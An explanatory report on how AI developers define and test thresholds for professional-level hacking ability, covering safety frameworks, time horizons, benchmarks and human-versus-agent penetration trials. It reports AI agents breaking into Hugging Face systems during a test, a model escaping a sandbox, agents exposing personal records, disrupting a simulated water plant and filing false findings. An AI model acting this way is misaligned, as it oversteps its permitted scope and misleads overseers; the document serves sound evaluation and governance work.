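# Defining professional-level hacking ability in AI systems and testing whether it has been reached

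## What a hacking threshold is and what it has to do

The companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for its ability to break into computer systems. Most have also written down, in advance, a capability threshold, which is the level of that ability at which they will run extra tests or add safeguards. Writing it down early matters because safeguards take time to build, and because a company that waits until the product is finished will decide under commercial pressure.

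These levels are hard to apply because companies define them in words but must decide yes or no whether a model has reached them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced this problem in the summer of 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. The company's highest level for hacking, "Critical", concerns a model that can attack well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, the date of *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra had. No instrument measures whether a system is "well-protected", so people had to judge whether the test results met the written definition, and months of work depended on their decision.

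Thresholds of this kind spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where developers made voluntary commitments on the safety of their most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Outside the Forum, Jackson, Raman and colleagues counted six firms that had promised a framework but not yet published one, and found others, including Nvidia, that acknowledged the danger without setting a threshold for it (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, 2026). There is no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds.

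### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold can be set on something other than ability. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds, based on computing power, capability, outcomes or risk. Quantities that are easier to measure are generally less informative about harm.

Compute thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and most of its requirements apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer can calculate the number of operations from its own records, but that number is a poor guide to hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that better algorithms can produce dangerous abilities with less computing power, so a fixed threshold may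 miss a small model that hacks well and catch a large one that does not. The count also stays the same whether the model works alone or with a full set of hacking tools.

Risk thresholds, at the other extreme, limit the harm itself by stating how likely and how large it may be. Aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because there is a long record of what fails on aircraft and how often. A comparable cap for hacking might be a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that a model's release leads to an attack costing $1 billion. To check it, an assessor would have to estimate how many criminals would use the model, what they would attack, and how quickly the targets could recover, all with very little historical data. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which the National Law Review summarises, gives numbers for the harm (more than 50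 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident) but not for its likelihood, which it describes only as "foreseeable and material".

Most developers have chosen a middle option between these extremes: capability thresholds, which are defined by something the model can do and can be tested before release. However, the test result doesn't account for the conditions in which the model is used. The same skill is less dangerous if only vetted users have access to it, or if defenders have already used it to fix their systems.

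Meta defines its thresholds by outcome. It names a harmful event, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and describes scenarios in which a model could cause it. Assessors then judge whether the model would make such a scenario possible. This ties the assessment to a real harm, provided that somebody has thought of the right scenarios and can stage them convincingly. In practice, an outcome threshold still relies on a capability, which is the part testers can measure. Jackson and colleagues report that the "enabling capability" Meta lists for the corporate takeover is the ability to solve hacking puzzles at a professional level.

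The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining the approaches by using compute to pick out models for closer study, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its abilities have changed materially. Jackson and colleagues object that current thresholds treat a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other. They make the more ambitious proposal of replacing the line with a network of probability estimates that assessors update as evidence comes in. This would force assessors to state their assumptions, but where data are scarce the estimates would come from expert opinion. Somebody would also still have to choose the probability at which a company must pause its training, because a company either pauses or does not.

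### What crossing the line triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets duties for two levels of ability. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers abilities that could open an unprecedented route to it. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

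For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it offers the model to outsiders, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model widely inside the company. It must also apply security controls throughout development. At Critical, the safeguards are also required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and the company must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The duties start earlier because a model that can break into hardened systems may be dangerous before any customer uses it. OpenAI names its own infrastructure as a possible target, alongside military and industrial systems.

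OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI therefore sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and bears the consequences if it has.

The threshold placed a considerable burden on OpenAI's work with Astra. In August the company paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the overhead of this monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work consumes. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is a false alarm. OpenAI also stopped one form of training on its newest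 models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The threshold accounts for only part of this delay, because OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident, which did not involve Astra, in which its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test.

Although the model had reached Critical, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released it broadly on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The company later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, and offered it to vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

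Misjudging a model does harm in either direction. If a developer wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it may give criminals access to a hacking tool with too few safeguards. If it wrongly decides that the model is above the threshold, it slows down defenders who would use the model to find and repair flaws. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work.

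### An intrusion, stage by stage

A chain of veterinary clinics might have a website where pet owners can upload photographs of their animals. The program that opens the photographs has a flaw, which is that it doesn't check whether the size stated in each file is correct. A thief uploads a picture that states a false size and contains hidden commands, and the website's computer carries out those commands when the program opens the picture. The picture is an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses a flaw to do something the system should forbid.

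If the people who maintain the photo program don't yet know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. Once someone discloses it publicly, usually together with a fix, it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure. N-days stay useful to attackers because many owners are slow to install fixes. They also take less skill to exploit, since the announcement and the fix both show where to look. Exploiting an N-day shows that a model can build the doctored picture, and exploiting a zero-day without help shows that it can also find the flaw.

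The clinics would be a hardened target if they kept all their software up to date and had strong defences around it. They might run the photo program in a sandbox, which keeps its commands away from the rest of the computer, and ask staff for a second proof of identity at each login. People disagree about how much protection a system needs to count as hardened. The Frontier Model Forum found limited consensus even on what counts as a security "best practice".

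Getting the picture opened is only one stage of the attack. The thief first finds out what software the website uses and who works at the clinics (reconnaissance). The thief may then get in through the exploit or through social engineering, such as a telephone call that tricks a receptionist into giving away a password. Once inside, the thief controls only the photo program's limited account and has to gain an administrator's powers (privilege escalation). The thief then moves from the website's computer to the one that holds the customers' records (lateral movement), and finally copies the records or locks them for ransom, while trying to stay unnoticed throughout the attack. The whole sequence is usually called the kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to work out which stages are bottlenecks for attackers, since help with a stage that was already easy changes little.

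### How testers imitate an intrusion

Testers seldom let a model attack a working business, so they build imitations. The smallest is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF. A tester puts the photo program alone on an isolated machine and hides a string of characters where only a successful intruder could read it. If the model returns the string, it has solved the task. A cyber range imitates the clinics as a whole, with a website, reception computers, a records server and invented staff accounts, so the model must get through several stages in a row. Ranges are more realistic than CTFs, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they may contain no defenders.

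A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring. Developers also hire security experts to probe a model freely, a practice called red-teaming. Some run controlled trials in which one group attempts hacking tasks with the model's help and another uses only a search engine. The difference in performance between the groups is the model's uplift.

A model's performance in any of these tests depends on its scaffold and its token budget. A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results, keeps notes and lets it try again. Scaffolds differ between developers, which makes their scores hard to compare. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a small budget can end an attempt that was going well. OpenAI therefore treats the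 result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do for other users.

Scores can also overstate a model's skill. A model may have seen the solution to a puzzle during training, which is called contamination, so a good score may owe more to memory than to skill. Another problem is saturation, which occurs when models solve nearly everything in a test and it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives saturation as the reason for retiring the CTF collection and another benchmark that the company had used to assess models for the High level.

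### Three questions and three definitions

People debating whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold often treat three separate questions as one: what ability the threshold refers to, what test would show that ability, and how much evidence is enough to act on.

The results for Astra show how easily this happens. OpenAI reported that the model, without expert guidance, found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits for both. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the same model and saw it use zero-days against real products, but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. These findings may not contradict each other. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", which is a question about the ability. They also set the model different tasks, so the gap may come from the tests. Even after settling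 both points, someone would still have to decide whether success against one browser and one operating system justifies treating the model as able to break into many such systems.

How much evidence is enough depends partly on the decision it supports. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some of its own work because it could not rule out that Astra had met the threshold. The formal finding that Astra had met it took more than three further weeks of testing. The Frontier Model Forum advises the industry against relying on any single test and concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of results would be conclusive.

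Developers and researchers have defined hacking ability in three ways. The first is whether the model performs as well as professionals who find and exploit flaws for a living. The second is what the model can break into, and with how little human help. The third is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it.

The same model can meet one definition and fail another. Suppose a model solves hacking puzzles as well as a professional but sets off every alarm on a guarded network. It would pass the comparison with people but fail against the defended target. It might still make a novice a capable intruder while adding almost nothing to an expert's work.

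## Defining the line by comparison with human experts

The most familiar way to set a hacking threshold is to compare the model with people who break into systems for a living. This is appealing because human effort gives very different tasks a common unit. Exploiting a faulty photo program, breaking a badly designed cipher and working out what a virus does all require different tools, and there is no direct way to compare their difficulty, but testers can measure how many hours each takes a skilled person.

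Hours are also easier for people outside the field, such as ministers, to understand than a benchmark score. Digital Today, a news outlet, reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, solved one task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thought an expert could need about 12 hours for it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) adds that timing people measures a task's difficulty more objectively than the alternatives.

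The time humans take to solve a task also roughly predicts how hard it is for models. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 CTF tasks from four competitions and recorded each one's first solve time, meaning how long the fastest human team took. These times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The researchers then tested eight language models on the tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded.

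The fastest team's time is an odd standard, though, because a typical professional working alone would usually need longer. One of the four competitions had 4,493 teams, and the record for a task can only fall as more strong teams enter. A threshold based on human performance therefore needs to specify which people the AI is being compared with.

### Which human

Professional hackers specialise. Web testers attack websites and the databases behind them. Reverse engineers work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Others focus on cryptography or on binary exploitation, which means corrupting a running program's memory to take control of it.

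For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The ten rated their own skills from 0 (no experience) to 10 (global expert). Their ratings averaged 7.4 for web work, 4.9 for both reverse engineering and binary exploitation, and 4.2 for cryptography. One of them, who runs a penetration-testing firm, chose 8 for web work but only 2 for reverse engineering, so a model could match this person at reverse engineering with very little skill.

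Some specialisms are narrower still, such as exploiting Google's Chrome browser, which is unusually hard because engineers have audited it for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) describes a benchmark of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Mythos, a model from Anthropic, got its own code to run in 21 cases, with occasional hints from a person. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two. On AISI's hardest CTF tasks, however, GPT-5.5 averaged slightly higher, at 71.4% against Mythos's 68.6%, according to Digital Today. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, the security firm that presented the browser benchmark, warned that its results might not carry over to web applications.

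Findings also differ on which specialisms suit AI. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an agent called CAI finished reverse-engineering puzzles 774 times faster than people, but took about twice as long as they did at cryptography. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), agents found cryptography comparatively easy and fell behind people at reverse engineering. Both may be right, because the first paper compared speed, the second compared solve rates, and they tested different agents. A threshold that refers only to "professional level" doesn't specify whether the model must reach it in every specialism, on average, or in just one. One may be enough to do harm, since a thief who needs a browser exploit can use a model that can't break ciphers.

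The human for comparison can also be chosen by experience. AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four tiers by the skill and experience a person would need to solve them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) gives the definitions below, along with the number of tasks in each tier for the 70 tasks, out of 96, that AISI uses to compare models over time.

| Tier | Person who could typically solve the task | Tasks in the subset |
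|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Has roughly 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Has 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Has more than 10 years | 8 |

The boundaries between skill levels are loosely defined. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) defined apprentice tasks as requiring less than one year of experience and expert tasks as requiring more than 10. The government's press release for that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, instead described an expert task as requiring up to 10 years. Years of experience are also only a rough guide to skill, because a decade of testing websites does not teach someone to exploit a browser.

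According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), no model could complete an expert-tier task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time. This does not establish expert performance, because AISI assigns the tier by how much experience it thinks a task calls for, not by how often people with that experience succeed. A 73% success rate would be below expert level if specialists solved nearly all of these tasks, but above it if they solved half.

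A ranking of tasks by difficulty may not hold for a model either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra solved 30% of the "Medium" challenges in one test suite, 39% of the "Hard" ones, and none of the "Elite" ones.

Competitions rank models directly against human entrants, but a model's rank depends on who enters and whom the organisers count. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, entered AI agents in a contest for which 8,129 human teams had registered. The best agent finished in the top 10%, but only 3,994 of the human teams had solved anything, and among those the agent was in the top 21%. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes an agent that reached the top 100 of 8,036 participants over a competition season in 2025. It broke into all eight of the easy and medium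 machines but failed on three of the five harder ones, including both at the highest level.

An AI system can be far better than most people who try a task and still fall short of the strongest human team. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes this result at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest. The analysis covers 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents working under human oversight. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams across all participants, but 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. The strongest human team may be the more relevant comparison for a threshold about attacks that only skilled groups can carry out.

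### The rest of a professional's job

Besides breaking into a client's systems, a penetration tester must stay within the agreed scope, keep services running, handle customers' data carefully and deliver a report whose findings are real.

Ho (2026), in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, scored these duties separately from technical success. Four models each had 30 minutes to attack a simulated business website and another 30 to attack a simulated water-treatment plant. Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten known flaws, far more than any other model, but during its run the plant passed only 17% of the checks for normal operation. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found the most flaws, eight of eleven, but it also exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeat views. Eight runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that a run can get the highest score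 on a test that only counts flaws and still be one a client would find unacceptable.

Producing valid reports is a separate skill too. FireCompass, which sells AI penetration testing, entered its agents in a programme on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people for reporting flaws. FireCompass reports in *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) that the system ranked third on the platform's US leaderboard for a quarter. Of the 150 reports it submitted in the main three-month period, 19 passed the platform's review, and another 58 described real flaws that somebody else had already reported. Another vendor, Pentest-Tools.com, surveyed 158 practitioners and reports in *We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said* that 87.8% of those who use AI to produce findings have to do significant manual checking before they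 trust those findings.

Researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies and attribute part of this to agents that accept plausible output as proof that an action worked. Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) reports that the researchers want tests to measure whether an agent locks users out or disrupts services, and whether it restores every file and setting it changed.

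Only some of this belongs in a threshold. A criminal does not have to write the victim a report and may want to crash the payroll system. But false findings waste a criminal's time too, and an accidental crash can alert the defenders. A developer that writes "professional level" into its framework could reasonably leave out clean-up and client care but still require that the model can correctly determine whether a break-in succeeded.

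### How a time horizon works

The most developed way to compare AI systems with human experts is the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. METR, a research non-profit, devised the method for software engineering, and several groups have applied it to hacking.

Testers begin with a set of tasks of different lengths. They record or estimate the time *t* that an expert needs for each, and then run the model on every task under fixed conditions. Its success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer. The testers fit a smooth curve to the results:

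P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h/t)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task takes an expert time *h*, the logarithm is zero and the model's chance of success is one half. Halving the task's length raises the logarithm by one, which multiplies the odds of success by e^b.

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a *b* of 0.7 has even odds of success on a four-hour task. Since e^0.7 is about 2, its odds roughly double each time the task length halves, to 2 to 1 at two hours (a 67% chance) and 4 to 1 at one hour (80%). The 80% horizon is h · 2^(−ln4/b), where h is the 50% horizon and ln4 comes from the odds of 4 to 1. For this model, that is about one hour, and the 95% horizon is 13 minutes.

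The same model can therefore have a horizon of four hours, one hour or 13 minutes, so a threshold such as "tasks that take an expert a working day" means little without a success rate. The right rate depends on the attack. A 50% rate may be enough for a criminal who can try again unnoticed, but one who faces alert defenders may need a higher rate because there may be only one chance. A 50% rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model solves every four-hour task on half its attempts, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, and trying again helps only in the first case.

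The horizon measures task difficulty, so the model's own speed doesn't affect it. GPT-5.5's ten-minute solution counts as success on a 12-hour task. But the horizon depends heavily on the estimates of human time. If every estimate in a test suite were double the true time, the horizon would also be double what it should be, though its growth rate would stay the same.

Early results for hacking varied widely. Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI agents in March 2025 could solve half of the challenges that took a median contestant about an hour. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes an earlier study of five benchmarks that put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes. The tasks and agents differed, so the choice of humans for comparison cannot explain the whole gap. But Peters concedes that the human times in that study relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates instead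 of timed professionals, and that every longer task came from a competition.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later brought in ten professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports that the firm put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours. The firm's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* (2026), offered participants tasks matched to their skills. This matching yields more dependable times, but it means the models are compared with specialists working in their own field. A general penetration tester would probably need longer for the same tasks, so the models' horizon would be longer if it were based on that tester's times.

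### AISI's results

AISI has timed experts on over a third of the tasks it uses to measure time horizons and relies on experts' estimates for the others. It reports horizons at an 80% success rate, and its figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, is 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. If a developer had set its threshold at 16 times the current horizon, it would have 32 months to prepare safeguards at the slower rate and 19 months at the faster one.

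The faster estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. Other groups' figures are close. AISI derives 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, and Lyptus Research found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore much firmer than the evidence for any particular horizon, which is also more vulnerable to error in the human times. If those times are all wrong by the same factor, the horizon changes but the growth rate doesn't.

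Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. The suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI lifted its cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, and on these tasks the success rate hardly fell. AISI says it could not calculate a horizon at all without the cap. It also has few human timings for these six tasks, so human completion time is least reliable as a measure at the task lengths needed to test the newest models.

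### What six successes can show

Suppose a developer set its threshold at 80% success on tasks that take experts at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved six out of six such tasks, but six are too few to show that it crossed the threshold. If the tasks were independent draws from all tasks of that length, a model with a success rate of *p* would have a p^6 chance of solving all six. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.61, so a perfect score shows, with one-sided 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 61%. A model with a true rate of 70%, which is below the threshold, would get a perfect score about 12% of the time.

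Certifying an 80% success rate takes 14 straight successes, because a model with a true rate of 80% has a 5.5% chance of solving 13 tasks in a row and a 4.4% chance of solving 14. Allowing one failure would raise the requirement to 22 tasks. Certifying 90% would take 29 straight successes. AISI's expert tier has the same weakness, since a perfect score on the eight expert tasks in its 70-task subset would establish a rate of only about 69%.

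Repeating the tasks does not solve the problem, because five attempts at each of six tasks produce 30 results about the same six tasks. The tasks may not be independent draws either, since two may involve the same kind of flaw, and a model that can exploit that flaw would solve both. There is also no list of all eight-hour hacking tasks from which to draw a fair sample.

The same arithmetic makes it hard for a developer to show that its model is below the threshold. A model that fails two of six tasks scores 67%, but its true success rate could easily be 80%.

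More human timings would not be very expensive. If three specialists each completed 14 eight-hour tasks, they would work 336 hours, which comes to about $20,000 at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for professional penetration testers. Browser specialists would probably charge more, and somebody would first have to build the tasks and keep them secret, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of halting a large training run by mistake. A harder problem is that some experts will give up. They leave no completion time, so averaging only the times of those who finish underestimates how long the task takes.

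### Agents and professionals on the same network

Lin and colleagues compared AI agents directly with professionals by having both test the same working network. The network had about 8,000 machines and belonged to a university's computer science department, which Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* identifies as Stanford's. Each of the ten penetration testers received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and up to ten hours to work. The researchers gave the same starting point to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and a separate module checks their findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten.

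Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity, meaning how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. The table gives the scores of the three highest-scoring people and four AI entries.

| Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Human 2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
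| Human 4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that combined several models beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank does not depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also be second on severity alone and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. Which human wins depends more on the formula, because Human 4 leads on severity but falls well behind on complexity.

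On a real network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in the ARTEMIS scaffold and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler one. On the Cybench puzzles, the same two combinations had solved 48.6% and 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. A developer that relied on the puzzles would have missed most of the gap between these two systems. Another agent, Incalmo, stalled early and found nothing, although it had reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory networks in a study that the San Bernardino reviewers cite.

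The human testers were better at using graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten found that they could take over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS found the same page but reported only minor configuration faults and moved on. People also made fewer false reports. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings each, of which two were invalid or duplicates for one version and five for the other. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login because the server had returned a code meaning "OK", but the server had actually sent it back to the login page. The best human testers were also more likely to use their initial access to get further in, while ARTEMIS tended to report what it had found and look elsewhere.

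ARTEMIS also had advantages over the human testers. It could investigate up to eight leads at once, while one of the strongest testers noted a promising server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the testers gave up on when their browsers refused to load the page because of its outdated encryption. It worked from the command line and told its tool to ignore the warning.

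When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it had trouble spotting the flaws but could exploit them once it knew where to look. The same model could therefore fall below a professional-level threshold when working alone and meet it when a person points it in the right direction.

The researchers contrast $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 configuration, which used only GPT-5, beat half of the humans. The configuration that placed second cost $59 an hour. According to an appendix, the team also designed a second version of its scaffold after studying how one of the participants had worked on this network. If that scaffold produced the second-place score, it had help that the human testers lacked.

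The researchers acknowledge that ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS are too few for a statistical test. The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed, so another ten might have produced a different ranking. Real penetration tests usually last one to two weeks, which would give people more time to build on what they find. The trial's models date from 2025, so its results offer little guidance on how GPT-6 Astra would rank.

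Few studies compare AI agents with human experts. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, finds that about 12% of the papers it covers compare their agents with people. It mentions one study that used professional penetration testers, and that study covered only privilege escalation.

The Stanford trial also lacked a realistic defence. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The ranking therefore reflects who found the most when no one was blocked. It does not show which testers, human or AI, an ordinary defender would have stopped.

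## Defining the line by what the system can break into

A second way to set a hacking threshold is to look only at which systems the model can compromise, without comparing it to professionals. The reasoning is that break-ins cause the harm. A veterinary chain loses the same records whether the intruder worked like a penetration tester or in a way no tester would. A model might, for instance, repeat a clumsy attack ten thousand times because each attempt costs almost nothing to run. Evaluators could rate that model as unskilled if they compared it with experts, but not if they listed the systems it broke into.

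Break-in tests also work on tasks that no person has completed. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* mentions a flaw that human researchers had failed to crack for over a year in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reproduced the flaw. Such a task can't be placed on a time-horizon curve because no expert has a completion time for it, but a tester can still record whether the model succeeded.

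If a flaw is new, the model cannot have memorised the solution. OpenAI's internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges in software similar to what the company runs itself, and all but one of the flaws involved are zero-days. GPT-6 Astra solved ten of the challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one. Astra may have drawn on general techniques from its training, but human specialists rely on those too. The software's maintainers can also check a new flaw for themselves, so the evidence does not have to depend on the AI developer's own account. The public has to wait longer to check it, because AI developers usually withhold the details until there is a fix.

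### What OpenAI and Meta wrote

OpenAI rates a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale. It could do this by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" by itself, or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce, "without human intervention", working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

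High is mostly about the volume of attacks and Critical about their novelty, which OpenAI considers more dangerous because defenders cannot predict a new kind of attack. But the two definitions use much of the same wording. A model that automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets triggers the duties for High, while one that devises new attacks on "hardened" targets triggers the much heavier duties for Critical. Which duties apply therefore depends a good deal on how "reasonably" is interpreted.

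A model has to meet only one of the two Critical conditions, so models with different skills could qualify. One that writes excellent browser exploits but cannot navigate an office network could meet the first, while one that has never found a zero-day could perhaps meet the second by combining known weaknesses in a new way.

Meta's list, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces as it stood in January 2026, includes two outcomes that involve intrusion. One is the fully automated takeover of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". Meta gives fully patched software and a second proof of identity at login as examples of such protection. This is easier to test than OpenAI's wording, because a tester could build a network with both protections. But Meta's examples don't settle whether that network would count if nobody were watching it for intruders.

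Meta's other outcome is the automated discovery and "reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities" in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Here "critical" describes the flaw, whereas in OpenAI's threshold it describes the system that contains the flaw. Meta's final condition makes the outcome depend on the defenders as well as the model. The same model could meet it in spring but not in autumn, because by then the defenders might have a similar model. That dependence makes sense in an account of harm, but an assessor would have to estimate how long each flaw would have gone unnoticed if the model had not found it.

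According to the Forum, nearly every member firm treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Anthropic points out that N-days, which the fix itself reveals, are in some ways more dangerous. Defenders used to have time to install the fix. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. A model that cut this delay to a few hours could do great damage without discovering a flaw. It might reach OpenAI's High level, but it would not meet the first condition for Critical.

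One test run fell between the two categories. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a challenge in which Sol had to run code outside a sandbox. Sol searched the software's public code and found a fix that the maintainers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out what the fix was for and broke out of the sandbox about five hours after the fix was added. The next release, which included the fix, came out four days later. The maintainers already knew about the flaw, so it was not a zero-day, but an owner who had installed every available release would still have been exposed. This success would therefore meet a threshold for attacks on fully patched systems but not one for zero-days.

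### The undefined words

OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many", or what counts as one system. V8 runs in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, in server software and in desktop programs such as Slack and Discord. Exploiting a single flaw in V8 could therefore count as breaking into one system or a dozen. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to, which covers many products but only two kinds of product.

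Counting systems also gives a minor program the same weight as a bank. One alternative is to add up the money an attacker could steal. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) did this for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Each model attacked simulated copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in the simulation, about 75% more than the next model. It was also the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, but the runner-up may have missed just one or two, so counting contracts could make the two models look almost equal. However, one or two rich targets can decide a money total.

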